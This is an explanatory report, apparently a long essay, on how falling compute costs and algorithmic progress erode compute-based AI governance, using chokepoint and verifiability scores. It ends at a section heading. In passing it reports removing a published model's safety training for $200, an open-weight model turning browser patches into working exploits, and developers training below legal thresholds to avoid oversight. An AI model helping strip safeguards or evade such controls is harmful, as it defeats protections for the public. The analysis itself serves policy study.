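# How falling compute costs change AI's chokepoint and verifiability scores over time

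## What the scores measure and why AI's depend on compute

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Writers in the field often look for lessons in technologies that governments have already had to control, above all nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Some of them compare the supply of AI chips to that of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb. The comparison depends on the high cost of training an advanced AI model, which takes thousands of scarce chips in large data centres. This means a few suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and outsiders can observe the data centres. But achieving a given ability takes less computing each year, so a comparison that was once sound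 may later mislead.

The comparison relies mainly on two scores. A technology's chokepoint score rates how far a few actors can deny others an input that the technology needs. Its verifiability score rates how reliably outsiders can check whether a party is keeping to agreed limits. Neither has an official scale, so analysts rate them in words, such as yes and no, or high, medium and low. A technology can score high on one and low on the other. Large dams have a low chokepoint score because many countries can build them, but a high verifiability score because satellites can see them. A small component that has only one maker and is hard to trace after its sale would score high on chokepoint and low on verifiability.

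### Compute, training and inference

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, chips run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjust the weights until its outputs improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to this process, all of which require human talent: data, algorithms (training methods and network design) and compute. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model, and specialised chips supply most of it.

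Compute is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total in FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.) Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that time, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would need more than 2,000 years to complete a run of GPT-4's size, and 10,000 chips would need about eleven weeks. At their assumed rental price of roughly $5.60 per chip-hour, the run would cost a little over $100 million.

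Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. One copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than were used to train it. But popular services run many copies, so most AI compute goes to inference. Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 percent of its own AI workload.

Lawmakers have mostly tied their rules to training. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds make sense because performance on the training task improves fairly regularly as compute, data and model size grow together, so a very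 large run is a sign of a very capable model. The sign is rough because skill at a particular task can appear suddenly or not at all.

### Snapshots and dates

Researchers who compare technologies often draw up a feature matrix, with a column for each technology, a row for each feature and a mark in each cell. The marks in a column form that technology's profile. The Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* drew its lessons for AI from nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions. One is strategic value, where AI stands out because it is highly valuable to both armies and businesses.

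In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, published by the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) assessed four technologies on four features, two of which are directly relevant to the scores.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High barriers to compete in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
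| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The chokepoint score draws on both rows, since a supplier can deny an input only if it is a physical thing that is hard to make. Verifiability has no row of its own and relies on the physical assets row, because inspectors need something to inspect. Encryption gets a "No" in that row even though it runs on computers, because Vermeer judges that it consists mainly of knowledge, algorithms and software that nobody can easily control. A technology gets a "Yes" for its hardware only if having the hardware means having the technology. Genetic engineering has low barriers but nearly always involves cell cultures or human subjects, which laws already govern.

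Of the sixteen cells in the full matrix, only the Internet's mark for barriers records any change. According to a footnote, the genetic engineering column applies to the time of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed to restrict recombinant DNA research, and both the technology and the perceived threat have changed since. The remaining marks have no date. The matrix is a snapshot comparison, with one mark per feature for each technology. A time-indexed comparison would give marks by date and state how fast they are changing.

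The matrix has no column for AI, but Vermeer offers three conditional answers. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor and control, then something like the nuclear regime may suit it, perhaps with an international agency. If AI poses minimal risks, the Internet's model, in which private bodies set standards by consensus, may be enough. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he points to the norms among genetic engineering researchers as a model and advises caution about copying US controls on encryption.

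Nuclear technology and genetic engineering are both dangerous, but they differ in the cost of entry and in how much control governments have over the physical assets. A fall in cost could therefore move AI from the nuclear case to the genetic engineering case without changing how dangerous it is. Vermeer writes that if people can eventually build dangerous models easily on general-purpose hardware, effective control of the physical assets may not be possible. His conclusion compares AI now with AI later, but it doesn't include dates or rates of change.

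Analysts can defend opposite scores for AI when the scores are undated. Vermeer finds that AI shares with nuclear technology an "extremely high threshold" of technology and expertise. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI has "far lower barriers to entry" than nuclear technology because models spread at little cost once someone releases the weights. The high threshold applies to the first developer to reach a capability and the low barriers apply to everyone who comes after a release, so a single undated score cannot represent both.

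### Four properties of compute

The case for giving AI high chokepoint and verifiability scores rests on compute. Sastry and colleagues claim that compute has four properties. It is detectable because large-scale training needs many chips, housed in buildings with heavy power and cooling. One cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon announced in 2023, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is also concentrated. At the time of their paper, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

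They then mark compute against the other inputs to training, and against the trained model that comes out.

| Property | Score it mainly supports | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Verifiability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | Verifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Excludability | Chokepoint | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
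| Supply chain concentration | Chokepoint | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The marks are theirs, but this report assigns the properties to the two scores based on what each score measures. Excludability and concentration count toward the chokepoint score because they let a few actors refuse an input to others. Detectability and quantifiability count toward the verifiability score because they let an outsider find a project and compare its size with an agreed limit. Concentration also helps with verification, because inspectors can start counting at a small number of manufacturers.

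Compute may score even higher than nuclear technology on chokepoints. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have just one. Compute looks weaker on verifiability. Uranium gives off radiation that helps inspectors trace it, but chips give off none. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. A cluster's capacity is easy to work out from its chips, but the FLOP that went into a particular model are harder to count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that there is no universal agreement on how to measure them and that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact figure. So even before considering changes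 over time, "close to nuclear" fits AI's chokepoint score better than its verifiability score.

The last column of the table matters most for what follows. A trained model is hard to detect and quantify. It scores "High" for concentration because few developers can produce the best models, which is largely due to the cost of compute. AI therefore owes its nuclear-like scores to compute, and will keep them only as long as the abilities that worry governments require a great deal of it.

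### The erosion argument

Sastry and colleagues themselves say when control through compute works best: when a given capability takes a large amount of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when using so much of it requires a large data centre. They add that long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed, better chips reduce the price of an operation, and progress in distributed training, which splits one run across separate sites, could remove the need for a single big building. AI at a given level of performance becomes, in their words, "somewhat less governable" each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

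1. AI's high marks rest on dangerous capabilities needing much compute.
2. The compute and the money needed for a given capability fall each year.
3. Governance must cover given capabilities, and not only the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given date.
4. Nothing restores scarcity or visibility at the same pace.

Therefore AI's chokepoint and verifiability scores fall over time.

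Some notation shows how the premises tested in the following sections fit together. Let *C* be the compute that a given dangerous capability requires on a given date, *A* the most compute that an actor can gather against the suppliers' wishes, and *D* the size of the smallest training run that inspectors can reliably detect. The chokepoint score for that capability is high while *C* > *A*, and the verifiability score is high while *C* > *D*. Under premise 2, *C* falls, and cheaper chips also raise *A*. Under premise 4, nobody can lower *A* and *D* as quickly as *C* falls. Since *A* and *D* are different quantities, the two scores may fail in different years.

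How long they last depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the yearly fall, which range from threefold to sixtyfold. If *C* starts at a hundred times *A* and *A* stays constant, the margin lasts a little over four years at the low rate and just over one year at the high one.

Premise 1 already has exceptions. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the compute behind models such as GPT-4. Researchers also used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Where a small model or a cheap modification is dangerous, the scores were never high, so falling compute costs have nothing to erode. For large general models, *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that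 a developer can train below a legal threshold and make up the difference at inference, for example by having the model attempt a problem many times. Training compute then understates what the model can do, though the extra attempts also use chips.

The argument probably depends most on premise 3. Cheaper training helps the leading developers as well as those behind them, and if greater scale keeps improving models, the most capable models at any date may still come from a handful of actors with enormous clusters. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that how much cheaper training weakens compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. A government that fears falling behind a rival cares about relative capability, so control over the largest clusters still helps it. Absolute capability matters more to a government that fears an AI-designed pathogen, because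 the existence of better models in 2030 won't make a model that can help design one any safer, except to the extent that those better models help with defence.

The obvious way to address premise 4 is to lower the thresholds as efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators be able to revise them quickly and do so when tests show a model matching earlier performance with less compute. This keeps the law up to date but does not make small clusters easier to find. *The Closing Window* considers the extreme case, in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. Control through compute would then likely be infeasible at any threshold. Governments could instead try to slow algorithmic progress itself by capping the compute available for research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation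 in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined such caps and found that only very tight ones would slow progress dramatically.

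## Cheaper capability and a moving frontier

The third premise of the erosion argument is that governance must cover given levels of capability, not only the frontier. One objection is that cheaper training also helps the leading developers. The objection's strength depends on how far ahead the leaders can stay and whether their lead protects anyone from the capabilities that others later gain.

### The access effect and the performance effect

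Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the path from money to a trained model into two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute, which buys a number of operations:

*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)

Here *b* is the compute budget, counted in operations, and *f*<sub>h</sub> is hardware price performance, which determines how many operations a given sum buys. Training then turns operations into performance:

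*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*)

Performance *p* is a direct technical measure, such as how well a language model predicts the next word in text it has not seen before. The function *f*<sub>a</sub> is algorithmic efficiency, and the equation assumes that the developer has enough data. Putting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money alone:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)) = *f*<sub>c</sub>(*i*)

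Pilz and colleagues call *f*<sub>c</sub> compute investment efficiency. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so a given sum *i* buys more performance at date *t* + 1 than at date *t*.

On a graph of performance against investment, *f*<sub>c</sub> is a rising curve, and greater efficiency shifts it up and to the left. A developer can then get the same performance for less money (the access effect) or higher performance for the same money (the performance effect). Because both effects come from the same shift, anything that helps a small developer catch up also helps a large one move ahead, unless performance has stopped rising with investment.

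Heim and Pilz give an example of three actors with different budgets. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a small AI company, spends a fair amount but does not try to lead. An individual or small research group has very little to spend. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, which nobody can reach at the start. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual or small group. But the large investor also keeps advancing. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the version written for a wider audience, the large investor already has a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary actor gets X.

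### A worked example in dollars

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today. Suppose also that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the operations each year, and that the operations a dollar buys double every two years, which is about 1.41-fold a year. These inputs are assumptions, and estimates of algorithmic progress in particular vary widely. The two rates multiply, so the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.41, or about 4.2, each year. After *t* years it is

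cost = $100 million ÷ 4.2<sup>*t*</sup>

The cost falls to $1 million, a hundredth of the original, after about 3.2 years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead, the cost falls about fourteenfold a year and reaches $1 million after about 1.7 years.

| Years from today | Cost if algorithms improve 3x a year | Cost if algorithms improve 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
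| 1 | $24 million | $7 million |
| 2 | $5.6 million | $500,000 |
| 3 | $1.3 million | $35,000 |
| 4 | $310,000 | $2,500 |

Two older cases that Pilz and colleagues describe fit the slower column better. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling roughly 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Actual costs also fall less evenly than the table suggests, because algorithmic improvements usually arrive as separate innovations rather than as a smooth yearly gain, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note in the peer-reviewed version of their paper.

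The example includes only the cost of compute for the run. A developer also needs engineers who can keep a large cluster working and knowledge of the better algorithms. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Developers without access to such methods have to rediscover them, hire people who know them or wait for a leak, so their costs fall more slowly than the leaders' do.

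### The case that the frontier stays controllable

If the leader in the example keeps spending $100 million per run, then after 3.2 years on the slower assumption that sum will buy what $10 billion would buy today. A company with $1 million will then be able to train a model with the original capability, but it will still have only a hundredth of the leader's compute, as it did at the start.

Leaders have increased their spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold, and that the cost of training them is growing 3.5-fold a year. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the leader in the example raised its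 spending 3.5-fold a year, it would be spending about $5.4 billion on a run after 3.2 years. The company with $1 million would have gained the capability by then, but the leader would be outspending it 5,400-fold.

Training costs seem to be growing faster than before, although estimates that cover different years and models are hard to compare. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. In their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they expected the largest models to cost over a billion dollars to train by 2027.

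Company accounts show how few actors can afford to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are a better measure of the size of the leading companies than of the price of one training run. Epoch AI counts five labs at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

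Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that more efficient algorithms would increase spending on AI compute. Better algorithms raise the performance a developer can expect from a training run of any size, so a very large run becomes a better investment. They also make AI services cheaper, and customers buy much more of them if AI can replace other things they pay for, especially labour. Spending on AI compute had already grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Many commentators had nonetheless expected greater efficiency to reduce spending eventually, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B in early 2025 with about a tenth of the training compute.

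This is usually called the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applied the label to AI, reporting that compute costs were plummeting while usage grew even faster. Epoch AI is wary of the comparison because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total energy use, and no economic law requires AI to be different. In its essay's history of computing, computers went from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000 as they became cheaper, but their share fell after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that buyers had enough computers, much as few people want a second smartphone. AI spending could level off in the same way if AI doesn't advance much beyond chatbots. If AI can instead automate a large part of human work, Epoch AI expects spending to keep rising, since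 labour takes about 60 percent of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 percent.

The cost of running the best models may also be keeping smaller actors out. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that frontier results on several science, mathematics and coding tests have required increasingly expensive inference, even though any given level of performance gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the best system costs ten times as much to run.

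Leaders tend to reach new capabilities first, which is the most useful part of this case for governance. Pilz and colleagues expect this to hold for dangerous capabilities too, which would give regulators a short list of companies to test and question. A leader could also use its better model to protect others, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues add that oversight of large investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

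That time may depend on how long spending can grow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Chips may be a harder limit. The leading labs' computing capacity has been growing faster than the world's because they have been taking a larger share of the total, and Epoch AI notes that once they hold most of the supply, their growth will be limited by the pace of chip production. A slowdown would not undo the leaders' advantage, but the gap would widen more slowly.

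### Performance ceilings

The performance effect keeps leaders ahead only while extra performance is worth having. Handwritten digit recognition passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on it today brings no meaningful advantage. Where performance has such a ceiling, the access effect continues after the performance effect fades, and smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues treat this as specific to particular applications, and add that leaders may still dominate where customers find it costly to switch.

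Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. They start from a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs:

*L* = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

The loss *L* measures how badly a model predicts text, and *C* is training compute. The constant 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining part by about 30 percent, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

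The paper then compares a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader's advantage in loss grows, peaks and then shrinks, even though its advantage in compute keeps growing. With the paper's growth rates, the peak comes a little over three years after the meek budget was last enough to train a frontier model. With an older scaling law that has a flatter slope, the peak comes after about ten years.

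This would be a serious problem for anyone relying on frontier capabilities to stay exclusive, but a small difference in loss can matter a lot. The paper shows that leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. To illustrate, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step task about 60 percent of the time, while a model that is right 95 percent of the time per step completes it about 8 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure that their model applies when developers train on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error and can learn things that human text does not contain. Much recent progress has come from such training.

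Their evidence is mixed too. The best models sold at a fixed low price came much closer to the overall leaders on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they used the number of weights as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen, though they call those data inconclusive. More recent figures show no general ceiling yet. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, the best score on its capability index, which combines many tests, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer reasoning methods.

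Being ahead of competitors can still matter when performance reaches a ceiling. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster system can take most of the profit, and in court, a lawyer only has to beat the other side's argument. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such contests with a marginal advantage. A government mainly worried about military or commercial rivals may therefore care about controlling the largest clusters long after ordinary users stop noticing differences between models.

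### Harms that depend on an absolute level

The distinction Sastry and colleagues draw between relative and absolute capability explains much of this disagreement. They expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall while the compute needed for a frontierève level rises. Rules aimed at the largest clusters can therefore keep covering the frontier while they gradually cease to cover older capabilities.

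Better models elsewhere reduce an absolute danger only if defenders can use them to prevent the harm. This is sometimes possible in cybersecurity, because attackers can no longer exploit a flaw that a defender has found and repaired. It is less likely in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model for predicting protein behaviour may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

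Cybersecurity has its own timing problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A stronger model could have found and fixed the same flaws earlier, but attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and users remain exposed until they receive the update.

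An uncontrollable model would be another absolute danger. A leading developer might recognise the problem and refuse to deploy it, but falling costs would still let others build it. A pause by the leaders would work only while few actors were able to build such a model.

There is less evidence that wider access has caused harm. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls of US adults in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments. It also couldn't show how likely rare catastrophes are.

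### The critical period

Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time from when a large investor develops a capability until many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. Governments and defenders can use that time to prepare. In the dollar example, the critical period for an actor with $1 million is 3.2 years on the slower assumption and 1.7 years on the faster one. For an individual with $10,000, it is 6.4 and 3.5 years, respectively.

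The date on which a capability becomes affordable for $1 million depends on chips and algorithms, not on the leader's budget. If a leader spends more, it discovers the capability sooner, so the critical period starts earlier and lasts longer. On the slower assumption, the cost of a capability first reached in a $1 billion run takes about 4.8 years to fall to $1 million. Heavy spending at the frontier therefore gives more warning but does not postpone wide access. It could even bring wide access forward, because compute is itself a significant driver of algorithmic progress, as Sastry and colleagues note.

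Measured critical periods are much shorter than these. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the cyberattack abilities of downloadable models with those of the best closed ones. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. In simulated company networks, where a model must link many steps into a complete attack, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Whether the gap is still closing is uncertain, since Epoch AI, using a different measure, put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

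The difference between years and months comes from the assumption in Pilz and colleagues' model that each actor can use only the models it trains itself. Z.ai, a well-funded company, trained GLM-5.2 and published the weights, so everyone with enough hardware to run it got the capability immediately, without waiting for training costs to fall to a few thousand dollars. In the three-actor example, a secondary actor that published its weights would likewise give the individual Capability X at once. Whether an individual could afford the training then hardly matters, because the critical period lasts only until the next well-funded developer catches up and publishes its weights.

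### One mark for the frontier and one for a fixed capability

Premise 3 therefore holds for harms that depend on an absolute level of ability, but is weak for concerns about rank. Governments have both kinds of concern, so AI needs two scores instead of the one that a snapshot comparison gives. The first section used *C* for the compute that a dangerous capability requires and *A* for the most compute that an actor can gather against the suppliers' wishes. For matching the frontier, *C* has been growing about fivefold a year. For a fixed capability, *C* falls by a factor of three a year on the slower assumption. In both cases, an actor with a constant budget can buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year.

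| | Reaching the frontier | Reaching a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Compute required (*C*) | Grows about 5x a year | Falls about 3x a year (assumed) |
| Margin over an actor with a constant budget | Widens about 3.5x a year | Narrows about 4.2x a year |
| Chokepoint score | High while scaling pays and few can afford it | High at discovery, then falling |
| Verifiability score | Helped by very large sites, though their workloads stay hidden | Falling as the necessary run gets smaller |

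When a capability is first reached, it is the frontier, so the two marks are the same. A year later, at these rates, matching the new frontier takes about fifteen times as much compute as reproducing the old capability. The right-hand column therefore needs to name a capability and give the date someone first reached it. On the slower assumption, a capability that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $1.3 million in 2026, while one first trained last month for $100 million would still cost nearly that much.

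## How fast algorithms cut the compute needed

The dollar example assumed that algorithms improve either threefold or tenfold a year. Published estimates include both figures but range from well below threefold to well above tenfold, partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things.

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give the leading developers for a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the result is possible, may know roughly how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the outputs of existing models (distillation). It is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress requires estimating what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them. The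 second premise of the erosion argument concerns catch-up progress, since it is about how much compute others need to reproduce a dangerous capability.

### Two ways to measure the rate

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a test score and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher then plots these models' training compute against their release dates and fits a line to estimate how much the compute needed to reach that score falls each year.

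Few models set such records, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If the training compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

The second method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this equation:

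*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *S* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *k* represents how much capability rises with compute, and *b* represents the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. The central values are 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which give a fall of about sixfold a year. A small error in *k* changes the result a lot because *k* is in the exponent.

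### The estimates

The standard historical figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, halving every eight months. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval for the annual reduction runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

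The *Rosetta Stone* paper covers newer models and a wider range of abilities. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They estimated *k* within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The first two generations imply that the compute needed falls fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the paper does not explain the difference. Across the three generations, the estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold.

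*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the line-fitting method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a separate line to the compute needed to reach it. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average that he weighted by his own judgement fell about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

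As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed falls roughly fortyfold a year, although the newer model also used many more words of reasoning to answer.

Ho reviewed this literature for Epoch AI, and his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. The estimate covers later stages of training as well as pretraining, and he warns that he might give a different number on another day.

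| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall | Interval | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Models from 2012 to 2023, mainly a statistical model | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined scores on 38 tests, statistical model | 6x | 1x to 50x (three Llama generations) | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, median | Models from 2023 to 2025, fitted lines | 16x | None given | 1.7 years |
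| MIRI, weighted average | Same models and method | 60x | None given | 1.1 years |
| MIRI, forecast | Scher's overall judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement from the literature | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 2.0 years |

The last column divides the logarithm of 100 by the logarithm of each rate. If we use the ends of Ho's interval instead of his best guess, a hundredfold fall could take from 1.2 to 6.6 years, so governments planning around compute can't rely on any single rate.

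### How far to trust the rates

Scher's individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, whose score Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. That gap arose because xAI had used a very large amount of compute, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week. The median is a better summary of Scher's data than the weighted average, because it stayed at 16-fold when he removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that critics consider inefficient, while the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold.

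Test scores may also rise faster than ability. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while the older Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 is probably better at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008, but no one measures that skill. Ho accepts that training for tests inflates the estimates, but he makes only a small correction because the newer models carry some of their skill over to other work. The compute needed for a dangerous ability that developers do not train for could fall more slowly than test scores suggest.

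Data are scarce on post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers refine a model with selected examples and reinforcement learning. Estimates that leave out the compute used at this stage make recent models seem to have needed less compute than they did, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. But estimates can also miss improvements in post-training methods, which makes the rate too low. Ho cites earlier work that found roughly a tenfold efficiency gain from the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in his sample, with Grok 4 as an exception.

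Parker Whitfill, who has also published estimates of the rate, criticised the 2024 study for assuming that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the study attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress, whereas it overestimates the rate if laboratories with little compute have the best methods. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating, since true growth could be up to nine times slower than the study found. If that applies to the exponential growth rate, threefold a year becomes about 1.13-fold. The *Rosetta Stone* paper partly avoids this problem by estimating *k* among models with the same methods, but it had only twelve such models.

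Ho still thinks the compute needed probably falls severalfold each year, because different methods point to it and individual cases agree. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. From this, he calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

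*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay sceptical of the high rates, suggests that Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the usable share of their capacity drops from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers get the share back to 60 percent, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but they have only made the new chips as productive as the old ones. Counting the growth in chips as well would then count the same gain twice.

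The essay also examines nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a fall of about 600-fold. The essay's guessed breakdown is a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from core algorithms and 2.5 from technical tuning. The gain excluding hardware is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is close to the bottom of Ho's interval. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and progress may have been faster for larger models.

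### Better data

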